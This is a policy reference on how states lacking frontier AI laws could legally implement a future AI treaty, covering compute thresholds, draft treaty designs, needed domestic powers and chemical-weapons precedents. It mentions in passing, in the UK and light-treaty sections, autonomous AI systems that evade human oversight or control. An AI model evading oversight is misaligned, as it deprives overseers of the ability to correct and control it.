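# Countries without a frontier AI law as parties to a future AI treaty

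## What counts as a frontier AI statute, and which host states lack one?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, most of them American or Chinese, and no treaty limits what those companies may develop. Politicians have begun to discuss one. In the United Kingdom, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) came out alongside a call for evidence on a global convention on AI safety and security. The committee wants the country to pursue the convention in 2027, while it holds the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies.

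The parties to a future AI treaty would be states, but companies own the models, so a government that joined would need domestic law it could enforce against those companies. Many countries where companies develop or run advanced models, or may soon do so, have little or no such law.

### Why a treaty between states needs national law

A treaty creates duties between governments. It does not usually bind private companies, and a court cannot fine a company for breaking a promise its government made to other governments.

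Under Article I of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, each state party undertakes never to develop, produce or stockpile chemical weapons. Article I does not bind private individuals, so the convention also obliges each state to pass its own laws. The officials preparing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) drafted a model for these laws. The model keeps almost all the wording of Article I but changes the subject from states to persons, so that "No person shall" develop, produce, acquire or stockpile such weapons. Once a parliament adds a penalty, a court can apply that rule to a private chemist who makes nerve gas.

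The Chemical Weapons Convention binds a state as soon as it ratifies, and the state must then adopt the measures the treaty requires, above all penal legislation, according to *National Implementation Measures*, guidance from VERTIC, a London organisation that helps governments write these laws. If a state ratifies but passes no legislation, it violates the treaty, but a chemist there who does what the treaty prohibits breaks no national law. Each party must also name a national authority, a public body that deals with the treaty organisation and with other parties, according to the OPCW.

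An AI treaty might require each party to prevent anyone on its territory from training a model above a certain size without permission. A party with no statute could ask a company to stop, but the company could refuse.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which governments began signing in Vilnius in September 2024, does little about the lack of frontier AI laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes it as the only binding international treaty on AI, but found that its risk provisions cover AI systems in general and include nothing specific to the capabilities of general-purpose models. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions surveyed had negotiated or signed the convention, and none of them took on a duty directed at such models by doing so. Each party puts the convention's principles into effect through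 its own law and, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, can choose how to treat the private sector, so a signatory could comply and still have no power over a frontier developer.

### The terms

The definition of frontier AI above is deliberately relative because the frontier moves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that governments care about these systems because they are highly capable, general-purpose, and could have capabilities dangerous to global security. Neither description would help an official decide whether a particular rule covers a particular model, so legislators have looked for something they can measure, usually training compute.

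Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb for the large language models behind most of today's AI is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with one trillion parameters, all of them active, and 15 trillion tokens of training text would need about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the figure of 10²⁶ that appears in some laws. For a country with data centres the same arithmetic gives a sense of time. A site with 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days.

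Developers can estimate the number of operations in a training run before it starts, which is convenient for rules that require notice or permission. But this number is a poor measure of danger, because better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations. A threshold that catches only the strongest models one year may catch ordinary ones, or miss strong ones, a few years later.

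A host state is a country on whose territory companies develop frontier models, or where the data centres that train or run them stand.

Soft law consists of principles, guidelines and voluntary commitments that nobody can be penalised for breaking. Most international rules for frontier developers are soft law. The G7's 2023 Hiroshima code, which has eleven commitments for developers of advanced models, is voluntary, and so are the commitments companies made around the AI summits between 2023 and 2026.

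A frontier AI statute is a law in force that places enforceable duties on developers of frontier AI because of what their models can do or how much computation trained them. The last condition excludes laws that apply to businesses generally, such as data protection law. *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2024), published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the UK as having binding law on data protection and online safety but soft law on AI. General laws may prove useful to a treaty party, but they give officials no reason to examine a training run in its own right.

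### Three laws near the line

Japan has an AI law, the AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, but for the purpose of a treaty it works much like soft law. The only direct obligation it places on businesses is to "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures, according to *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, an analysis from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank. The Act has no penalties and no category for risky or highly capable models. Officials can gather information and give advice, and Japanese news outlets expect that they could publish the names of companies in serious cases. FPF thinks that publicity may be a powerful deterrent in Japan, where companies prize their reputation. That may be true for companies with customers to lose, but a treaty party must also be able to compel companies that don't mind bad publicity, and the Act gives Japan no means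 of doing so.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, narrowly qualifies as a frontier AI statute. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters from the US International Trade Administration, describes extra duties to identify, assess and reduce risks for "large-scale advanced AI systems", with training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP among the criteria. That trigger fits the definition used here, and the ministry in charge can issue corrective orders and fines. The duties are light, however, and the highest fine is 30 million won, about $21,000. During a grace period of at least a year, the ministry is generally holding back from investigations and fines except where serious social harm occurs. The Act still counts because the definition requires the legal power to enforce, whatever the size of the penalty, though one could argue that duties backed by a fine no large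 developer would notice, and not currently enforced, are enforceable only on paper. The definition sets no minimum penalty because raising a fine takes an amendment, while creating a regulated category takes a new law. South Korea therefore serves as the comparison for the countries that have no such statute.

The United Kingdom is harder to place because its law is changing. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which extends security duties for essential services and their digital suppliers, was not yet law at the start of December 2026. The government tabled an amendment on AI-related cyber incidents on 19 October, with secondary legislation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The Commons considered amendments from the House of Lords on 24 November, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December, according to Business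 Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

The scope of that amendment is debatable. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece hostile to the change, argues that it would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. On this reading, a developer is covered as a "critical supplier" when, for example, an energy company or a data centre uses its model. If Smith is right, these powers would be backed by sanctions, but they would still depend on who uses the model. A developer could train the most capable system in existence and stay outside the law as long as no essential service relied on it. Even if it passed, the bill would not be a frontier AI statute, although it could give the government some power over companies that it now has to persuade.

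Ministers have suggested they may go further. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) included the AI minister's promise to "legislate wherever necessary" and a plan to explore using the bill against loss-of-control risk, meaning autonomous systems that evade human oversight. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were also considering whether to take powers to limit access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. Such a power would come closer to the definition, because whether it applied would depend on the AI system itself. The UK still has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in November 2026.

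### Who has frontier rules, and why the United States is a special case

As of late 2026, the European Union, California and New York have frontier AI rules. The EU's AI Act places additional duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and New York's statute takes effect on 1 January 2027. China has such rules in part. It requires security assessments and registration for many generative AI services, but these requirements depend on whether the service is open to the public, not on the model's capability.

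Two of those jurisdictions are American states, and Congress has passed no frontier AI statute, so the United States fits neither the group of countries with a law nor the group without one. In practice, the lack of a federal statute leaves a smaller gap than it suggests, because several of the leading developers have their headquarters in California and already have legal duties there.

State law is a weak basis for joining a treaty. The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties, so only the federal government could join, and it would be responsible to the other parties for compliance in all fifty states. California could put the country in breach by amending or repealing its law, and developers in states without a statute would have no obligations under state law to begin with. Congress could not solve this by ordering California's officials to carry out the treaty, because the Supreme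 Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress may not compel state officers to administer a federal programme.

Congress can still legislate, because it has broad power over interstate and foreign commerce. The obstacles are politics and the division of powers, since the United States already has the companies, the expertise and working examples of frontier AI law.

### What a host state hosts

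A host state's law is strongest over what is physically in its territory, so it matters whether the state hosts a developer, a data centre or a testing institute.

A state where a developer has its headquarters and staff can question the people who decide what to train and when to release it, order them to stop, and prosecute them. South Korea and Japan both have companies that build general-purpose models, though these trail the leading American and Chinese ones. The UK is a disputed case. Smith writes that it has no developer of general-purpose models of its own, but this excludes Google DeepMind, which is based in London and owned by the American company Alphabet. British law can clearly bind people who work in London, but it is much less clear whether it could control a model whose owner, computers and release decisions may all be abroad.

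A country that hosts data centres for foreign developers has the buildings, electricity and chips, but the people who decide what runs on them are elsewhere. The Gulf states are the leading examples. In May 2025, OpenAI, the Emirati company G42 and several partners announced a one-gigawatt computing site in Abu Dhabi. Such a government can cut the power or inspect the buildings, but it may have no one in the country to question about what a model can do.

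A host state without such a statute could also give up some of the legal control it has. According to *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide from the international law firm CMS, Saudi Arabia has no AI-specific law, and its AI guidelines are not binding unless another law gives them force. The only draft law with "AI" in its title, the Global AI Hub Law of April 2025, would create data embassies, where foreign entities could keep data in the kingdom under their own governing law. The government has not enacted it.

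The third thing a country can host is expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models with their developers' consent. According to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, it has more than 100 technical specialists. In October 2026 it was evaluating new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A treaty body would need people who can do this work, and few governments employ them. However, AISI is not a regulator. Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent the preceding weeks in talks with the laboratories and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The government would have had less to negotiate if AISI had a statutory right of access.

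Many countries host more than one of these. In the table, a date in brackets marks the year an instrument appeared.

| Country | What it hosts | Kind of instrument |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Leading testing institute; Google DeepMind's headquarters; data centres | Soft law; cyber-security bill before Parliament |
| Japan | Developers behind the frontier; data centres; testing institute | Promotion law without penalties |
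| South Korea (comparison) | Developers behind the frontier; data centres; testing institute | Frontier AI statute with light duties |
| United Arab Emirates | Data centres for foreign developers; state-backed developers | Soft law: national strategy and charter (2024) |
| Saudi Arabia | Data centres, existing and planned; state-backed developer | Soft law; draft data-embassy law |
| Qatar | Planned data centres | Soft law: national strategy and guidelines |
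| Canada | One developer of note (Cohere); data centres; testing institute | Voluntary code (2023); federal AI bill lapsed in January 2025 |
| India | Data centres; developers of smaller models | Governance guidelines (2025) |
| Australia | Data centres | Voluntary guidance (2025) |
| Singapore | Data centres; testing institute | Voluntary model frameworks |
| Malaysia | Data centres for foreign companies, many in Johor | Voluntary guidelines (2024); government bill in preparation in early 2026 |

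## What would an AI treaty require a state to be able to do at home?

No treaty yet obliges any of these countries to control frontier development, so this section draws on the duties in proposals. Some proposals would ban large training runs, while others would only require companies to test their models and report accidents. A government needs much more law to enforce a ban than to require testing and reporting.

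### How near a treaty is

Diplomacy has so far produced calls and declarations. On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the companies that build these systems must also be accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A framework need not be a treaty, but governments cannot make companies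 accountable with a declaration among themselves.

On 9 November, two weeks before the Barbados summit, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, probably because the text stayed open to new endorsements. Among the host states without a frontier AI statute, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada signed, while the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar did not. The United States, China and Google did not sign either.

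The French group CeSIA said that the Call lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). That is fair, since nobody can penalise a signatory for ignoring it. Signatories do make one promise that would be demanding if anyone enforced it, which is to ensure "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that competent national authorities set or recognise. Britain and Japan have signed, but neither has an authority with the power to impose such standards on a frontier developer.

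Britain wants to go further during its G20 presidency in 2027. The call for evidence on a global convention, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee issued on 18 November, commits the government to nothing, but on 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants agreement on four guardrails:

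- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- the technology serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham did not say the compact would be binding, and none of the guardrails is a ban or a licence. Even so, British policy has moved quickly. On 11 September a peer asked what talks the government was holding on international rules for superintelligent AI. The minister's reply of 28 September, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described cooperation between testing institutes but did not mention treaty talks.

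The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have yet to commit to an AI treaty. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both. In September President Trump brought together leading AI executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Any agreement governments reach in 2027 will therefore probably be closer to testing and reporting requirements than to a ban. The strictest proposal is still the best place to start, because a state whose laws could implement it would need to add little to comply with a milder treaty.

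### A ban above a threshold

The idea of a treaty that caps training compute goes back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which drew on principles from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The most detailed version is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full treaty text with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers believe that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use compute.

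The draft treaty divides training runs into three bands. Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP. Each party must ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, as well as any further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the party must report each run to the treaty's technical body in advance, with an estimate of the compute, and give the body's staff supervised access to all the training code and data. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must then both approve the run in writing.

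These limits are low. The ban begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, one hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP in South Korea's rules. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, used about three times the permitted amount. A site with 100,000 chips would need 29 days to pass 10²⁶ FLOP but only about seven hours to reach 10²⁴. A country that copied an existing frontier AI statute would not regulate most of the training runs this treaty covers.

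The duties on hardware matter most to countries that host data centres. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a facility that the state has declared to the technical body. Scher and colleagues chose that threshold because 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. Each party would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' location, type and quantity. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips, even within the country.

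Private owners could keep their chips but would have to accept continuous checks on how the chips are used. These might include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use and repeat runs of declared work. If the technical body could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. A law that covers only developers would not impose most of these duties. In Abu Dhabi or Johor they would fall on the company that owns the building or the chips, and in Britain they could fall on a university.

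The draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues concede that this is normally a bad idea, but they cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could do with 10²² FLOP what takes 10²⁴ today, and the ban would no longer prevent much. Each party would need a domestic agency to keep in contact with researchers and punish prohibited work, and would have to pass or amend laws to allow those penalties. The restrictions extend to publishing and teaching, so in many countries they would raise constitutional questions about free expression that a limit on data centres would not.

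Two features of the draft would be awkward for a national legislator. First, it presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A criminal court might not accept this presumption, so a statute would do better to make the unapproved run itself the offence. Second, in urgent cases the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the change would need approval from an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China. No parliament could amend a statute that fast, so the thresholds would have to sit in regulations under an enabling act, a short law that lets ministers make detailed binding rules later. This arrangement would also help if a party left the treaty, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) would allow in extraordinary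 circumstances. Ministers could then withdraw the regulations without repealing the act.

A party that failed to control its companies might face pre-emptive action. *Article XII* of the draft, as published online, invokes the right of self-defence and contemplates such action to prevent superintelligence. Few governments would accept that today. The drafters agree that the political will is missing, and they said so again in a conference version published in July (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026).

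### A licence or a test

Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed a less intrusive arrangement in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would set minimum standards and certify jurisdictions rather than companies. The model comes from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering, where international bodies examine how well governments supervise their own industries. States could refuse imports whose supply chains involve AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could stop selling specialised chips to that jurisdiction. Losing those chip sales would be a severe sanction for a country that imports all its advanced chips, as the Gulf states do.

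The 2023 proposal leaves the content of the standards to later agreement, but certification would suit a licensing treaty well. Each party would promise that nobody on its territory trains a model above a threshold without a national licence, and every licence would include agreed minimum conditions on testing and security. The treaty body would audit the national regulator, and the regulator would oversee individual training runs, so no foreign inspector could veto a company's work.

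The arrangement depends on regulators who are willing to refuse licences. Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries known for lenient supervision, and a state that earns money from data centres would have a similar reason to grant licences too easily. Certification is meant to prevent this, but it would work only if the treaty body were willing to decertify a country with powerful allies.

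A light treaty would require only testing and incident reports, and its terms might resemble those of the Paris Call. Under the Call, developers disclose what their models can do and the risks they know about. They support outside evaluation "where appropriate" and keep a way to shut down their models, including during training. Governments and companies share information about serious incidents, and governments give whistleblowers a confidential channel.

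Making these promises binding would still take legislation. A developer that now lets AISI test its models could withhold the next one, and no general rule requires it to report that a model evaded control. But the legislation could be short. The weakness of a light treaty is that a government might learn from a test that a model is dangerous and have no legal way to stop its release.

### Seven powers

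The treaties rely on much the same domestic powers. The checklist below is this reference's own synthesis of the drafts. Each power is included because some treaty duty would fail without it.

1. Ban and punish unauthorised development. Without an offence, a company that trains a forbidden model has broken no law. The penalty also has to matter to a business that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a run, which South Korea's maximum fine of about $21,000 would not.

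2. License. A state that can only ban has to forbid everything above the threshold or allow all of it. With a licence, officials can permit a run on condition that the developer protects the model from theft, for example, or pauses for tests halfway through. Even MIRI's draft lets the technical body make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

3. Require declarations, from chip owners as well as developers. The state cannot otherwise fill in a register or know which runs need a licence. Intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 advanced chips for themselves, according to Scher and colleagues, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think that fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

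4. Inspect, and admit international inspectors. Without inspection, a declaration is only the company's word. A treaty does not usually give a foreign official the right to enter a private building, so unless national law does so the owner can lawfully turn the inspector away.

5. Order a stop. A prosecution takes months or years and a training run may take weeks. The order has to take effect at once, with any appeal afterwards.

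6. Reach nationals and companies abroad. Otherwise a company can do over a network connection what the law forbids it to do at home. The commentary to MIRI's draft gives the case of a company in one country whose employee in another operates chips in a third.

7. Run a national authority that may share confidential information with the treaty body. Somebody has to receive the declarations and answer questions from abroad. Officials who pass on a company's training code without a legal basis may themselves break the law on trade secrets, and if they keep it to themselves the treaty body has nothing to check.

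Whistleblower protection and control over chip sales could arguably be added to this list. Whistleblower protection would help inspectors a great deal, but a state could meet most of its treaty duties without it. Control over chip sales is essential to MIRI's draft, but a government could handle it through declarations and licences or under the export-control law it may already have.

Governments could also abuse some of these powers. A government that tracks researchers and monitors data centres could use the same information against its critics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think uncontrolled superintelligence would concentrate power far more. Courts and appeals could help prevent such abuse, but the host states differ widely in how independent their courts are.

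| Power | Ban above a threshold | Licensing treaty | Testing and incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban and punish | Yes, including some research | Yes, for unlicensed runs | Only for failing to test or report |
| 2. License | Yes, for runs below the ban | Yes | No |
| 3. Require declarations | Training runs and chips | Training runs, through licence applications | Models and serious incidents |
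| 4. Inspect | Continuous, with foreign inspectors on site | National inspectors, whom the treaty body audits | Access for testers |
| 5. Order a stop | Yes | Yes, including by suspending a licence | Not strictly |
| 6. Reach abroad | Yes | Yes | Only to obtain reports |
| 7. National authority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### A late declaration

Suppose a host state has joined a licensing treaty with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A company there rents 20,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, from a data-centre operator and plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The run will cross the threshold on day 15 and finish on day 44.

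The company declares the run on day 20. It says it had planned a smaller model and kept training because the early results were good. If the law requires a declaration before training starts, and a new one whenever the plan grows past the threshold, the authority needs only two dates to prove a breach. If the law only requires companies to declare large runs, the company can argue that it has now done so.

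The authority then finds that the company has no licence. It could grant one late, with conditions, if the company's safety work is good. Otherwise the company has committed the offence of unlicensed training, and prosecutors can charge it and perhaps its directors. But a trial might begin the following year, and the model will be complete in just over three weeks.

On day 22 two inspectors arrive, one from the national authority and one from the treaty body. The company refuses to let them in because other customers' data sits on the same machines and the foreign inspector might pass the company's methods to a competitor. A good statute would address these reasonable worries in advance. MIRI's draft, for example, forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices from the site. If the statute grants a power of inspection, the authority can get a warrant and treat further refusal as a second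 offence. The statute has to bind the data-centre operator too, because the operator controls access to the building and the developer may have no staff there.

The authority issues a stop order on day 25, when the run has reached about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each further day adds roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than two-thirds of the total at which MIRI's draft would ban a run. The order goes to both the developer and the operator, because the operator can cut off the chips without the developer's agreement.

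By then the company has moved the work to rented chips in a country outside the treaty. Its engineers have copied over the checkpoint, the saved state of the half-trained model, and now operate the foreign chips from the same office. A full checkpoint for a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 14 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can carry in a little over three hours.

The stop order cannot stop a run that has moved abroad if it covers only the host state's territory and the law treats training as happening where the chips are. If the licensing rule applies to the company wherever it trains, the run is still illegal, and the authority can act against the managers and bank accounts that remain in the country. But the company could reincorporate abroad and hire foreign engineers, which would leave the host state with little power over anyone except its own citizens. Forbidding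 the export of the checkpoint would help, because the offence would then be complete before the model left the country.

Finally, the authority has to share what it knows about how far the run has got, where the checkpoint went and what the company has declared the model is for. If the law allows it to share this in confidence, the treaty body can warn the other parties, which can press the new host country or stop selling it chips. If the new host were itself a party, its own authority could use the information to order the run stopped that day. An authority bound to secrecy could report only that a company had broken the rules, without naming the company or saying where the model had gone.

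## How does a treaty duty become a rule for companies, and what happened when states joined treaties without one?

In the example of the late declaration, the authority needed a basis in national law for every step. The host state's constitution determines how much of that basis a treaty can provide by itself.

### Dualist and monist systems

In a dualist system such as the United Kingdom's, a treaty has no effect inside the country until the legislature passes a statute giving it effect. UK ministers can make treaties without a parliamentary vote, so if treaties changed domestic law, ministers could legislate by making an agreement with a foreign government. The Supreme Court restated the rule in the 2017 *Miller* case on leaving the European Union.

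In a monist system, a ratified treaty becomes part of national law, usually once the government has published it, and a court can apply it without a statute. Japan and South Korea are broadly monist.

Even a monist state would need to pass legislation to carry out most of the duties that matter in an AI treaty. Suppose a treaty provides that each party shall prohibit unlicensed training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. A prosecutor in Seoul who charged a company under that provision would be relying on a duty that binds South Korea, not the company. The provision also sets no penalty and names no licensing authority. Constitutions also tend to allow punishment only under a statute. Article 12 of South Korea's constitution does this, and Japan and Qatar have similar rules. Saudi Arabia's Basic Law requires punishment to have a basis in either sharia or a statute.

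Licences and inspections face the same difficulty. An official needs legal power to refuse a licence, a company that is refused one needs somewhere to appeal, and inspectors need a right of entry that binds the building's owner. Monism helps in limited ways. A court can read an ambiguous statute in line with the treaty, and provisions that are complete in themselves, such as the immunities of foreign inspectors, may apply at once.

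The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997. Its constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", but Congress still had to pass an implementing act, which it did in October 1998. International inspectors did not begin visiting American industrial plants until 2000.

### How six states ratify and legislate

In the United Kingdom, a minister must publish a treaty and lay it before Parliament. The government can ratify if 21 sitting days then pass without either House resolving against it, under section 20 of the UK Parliament's *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*. That takes a little over five weeks when Parliament sits four days a week. The rule began as a custom that governments had followed since 1924, according to the UK Government's *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 Explanatory Notes*. If the Lords object, the government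 can ratify anyway once it has explained why, but if the Commons objects, the explanation starts a new 21-day period, according to the UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements*. MPs could in theory keep objecting indefinitely, but nobody has to give them a vote.

Passing the statute takes longer. British governments normally get the implementing law through Parliament before they ratify, so that the country is not in breach from the first day. No law requires this, but ratification of an AI treaty that called for new offences would in effect have to wait until Parliament passed a bill.

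Article 73 of Japan's constitution lets the Cabinet conclude treaties with the approval of the Diet, the parliament, given beforehand or, depending on circumstances, afterwards. Article 98 requires the country to observe its treaties faithfully, and the prevailing view is that a treaty ranks above ordinary statutes and below the constitution. But Article 73 also forbids the Cabinet to create penalties by order unless a statute authorises them, so the Diet must pass a law to enforce the treaty as well as approve it.

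Japan had no law specifically forbidding the making of sarin when the cult Aum Shinrikyo released it on the Tokyo underground in March 1995. Japan had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 but had not yet ratified it. The Diet passed an act to carry out the convention within weeks of the attack, and Japan ratified the convention that September.

Article 6 of South Korea's constitution gives a treaty the same effect as domestic law once the government has concluded and promulgated it. Article 60 requires the National Assembly's consent to several kinds of treaty, including those that restrict sovereignty, impose a major financial burden or concern legislative matters. A treaty that admitted foreign inspectors to Korean data centres would need consent on at least one of these grounds. Because treaties and statutes have equal rank, a later statute could override the treaty in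 domestic law, but South Korea would still be bound by it under international law.

The three Gulf monarchies ratify treaties and make laws by decree. In the United Arab Emirates, the cabinet drafts laws, and the Federal Supreme Council, made up of the rulers of the seven emirates, ratifies them together with the president. The council also ratifies treaties. In Saudi Arabia, Article 70 of the Basic Law requires a royal decree for both statutes and treaties. Under Article 68 of Qatar's constitution, the emir concludes treaties by decree and sends them to the Shura Council, an assembly. A treaty there has the force of law once it is ratified and published, but one that affects sovereignty or citizens' rights, or that would amend existing law, takes effect only when the state issues it as a law.

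In these countries the people who ratify a treaty also control the legislation that carries it out, so the law can follow quickly. The UAE joined an amended convention on liability for nuclear accidents in August 2012, as Emirates 24/7 reported, and issued a matching law by October. The preamble to that law, the UAE Government's *Federal Decree by Law No. 4 of 2012*, cites the decrees that ratified the treaties. No opposition party could have delayed the law. But a ruler can repeal a decree as quickly as he issued it, and a decree does not by itself produce trained inspectors.

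### The missing chemical weapons laws

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best test of whether states that promise to legislate do so, because almost every state has joined and its secretariat has counted national laws for more than two decades. Article VII requires each party to pass penal legislation, apply it to its nationals abroad, name a national authority, and tell the OPCW, the body that oversees the treaty, what laws it has passed.

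Parties were slow to pass the laws the convention required. By October 2003, more than six years after it took effect, about 60% had reported on their laws and only about a third had legislation covering all the key areas, according to *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025). That month, the parties' annual conference adopted an action plan that offered help with drafting laws and set a deadline of November 2005. Many parties missed the deadline, and the conference made further decisions on the subject in 2005, 2007, 2008 and 2009.

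The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) gives the latest count. On 31 July 2025, 130 of the 193 parties had laws covering all the minimum measures, 36 had laws covering some of them, and 27 had none or had reported none. In 2013, when the OPCW adopted its present criteria, 107 parties had laws covering all the measures. That number has therefore risen by about two a year, and at that pace the remaining 63 parties would need another three decades.

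Governments reported these figures themselves, and some are old. The entry for Comoros, which the OPCW lists as having full legislation, dates from 2011. Only nine of the 27 parties without laws answered the OPCW's request for an update in 2025. The real position is unlikely to be good, though it could be somewhat better or worse than the count.

Some measures are much more common than others:

| Measure | Parties with it in full, July 2025 (of 193) |
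|---|---|
| National authority | 192 |
| Legal basis for making regulations | 142 |
| Penalties that reach nationals abroad | 132 |
| Protection of confidential information | 127 |
| Access for inspectors | 118 |
| Licences for plants making the most dangerous chemicals | 114 |

The convention requires the last three only of parties with chemical facilities to declare, so not every gap in those rows is a breach. Even so, those rows contrast sharply with the top one. Every party except Somalia has named a national authority, which a government can usually do without asking parliament. Kenya has belonged to the OPCW since 1997 and still has no implementing law. If an AI treaty's progress were measured by the number of national authorities, it would probably look successful within a few years, but we would learn very little about who could stop a training run.

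Even among states that passed laws, the time between joining and legislating varied widely. New Zealand brought its *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1996* into force on 29 April 1997, the day the convention took effect. Singapore became a party that June, and its act dates from 2000, according to Singapore Customs. Uganda joined in 2001 and passed its *Toxic Chemicals Prohibition Control Act* in 2016.

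The OPCW has responded to missing laws with reminders, model texts, legal advice and workshops. In July 2025 it brought a delegation from the Marshall Islands, a party since 2004, to its headquarters to discuss a draft bill with three of the country's parliamentarians. The conference can suspend a member's rights, as it did to Syria in 2021 over the use of chemical weapons and undeclared stocks, but governments have shown no willingness to punish one another for unfinished legislation.

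All eleven host states in this reference's table, from the United Kingdom to Malaysia, have chemical weapons laws that cover every minimum measure. This is encouraging for AI, because these states evidently have the lawyers and officials to implement a demanding treaty. Most of the parties without such laws are small or poor and have little chemical industry, which may be why the gaps have done limited damage so far. Similar gaps might do more damage under an AI treaty, because a foreign company can bring its own chips, money and engineers to a country that has no AI industry. If such a country joined the treaty but passed no law, companies would have a reason to move there.

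States have also been slow to update their existing laws. In November 2019, after the poisoning in Salisbury the year before, the parties agreed to add new families of nerve agents to the convention's list of the most dangerous chemicals. The change bound every party from 7 June 2020. Five years later, 82 parties had brought it into national law or had laws that applied it automatically, 12 were working on it, and the other 99 had either done nothing or not told the OPCW. Laws that refer directly to the convention's list needed no amendment, but countries that had copied the list into a statute had to change the statute.

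An AI treaty's compute thresholds would need revising far more often than the OPCW's list of chemicals. A host state could write its law so that the treaty's current threshold applies automatically, though some constitutions may not let a foreign body change the scope of a crime. Otherwise the state would need an enabling act.

### Resolution 1540

In April 2004 the UN Security Council tried to create the duty to legislate without waiting for states to join a treaty. Investigators had just exposed the network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology, and the Council feared that terrorists might buy it too. Resolution 1540 requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to control related materials, including at borders. The Council acted under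 Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds all members whether or not they have joined the weapons treaties.

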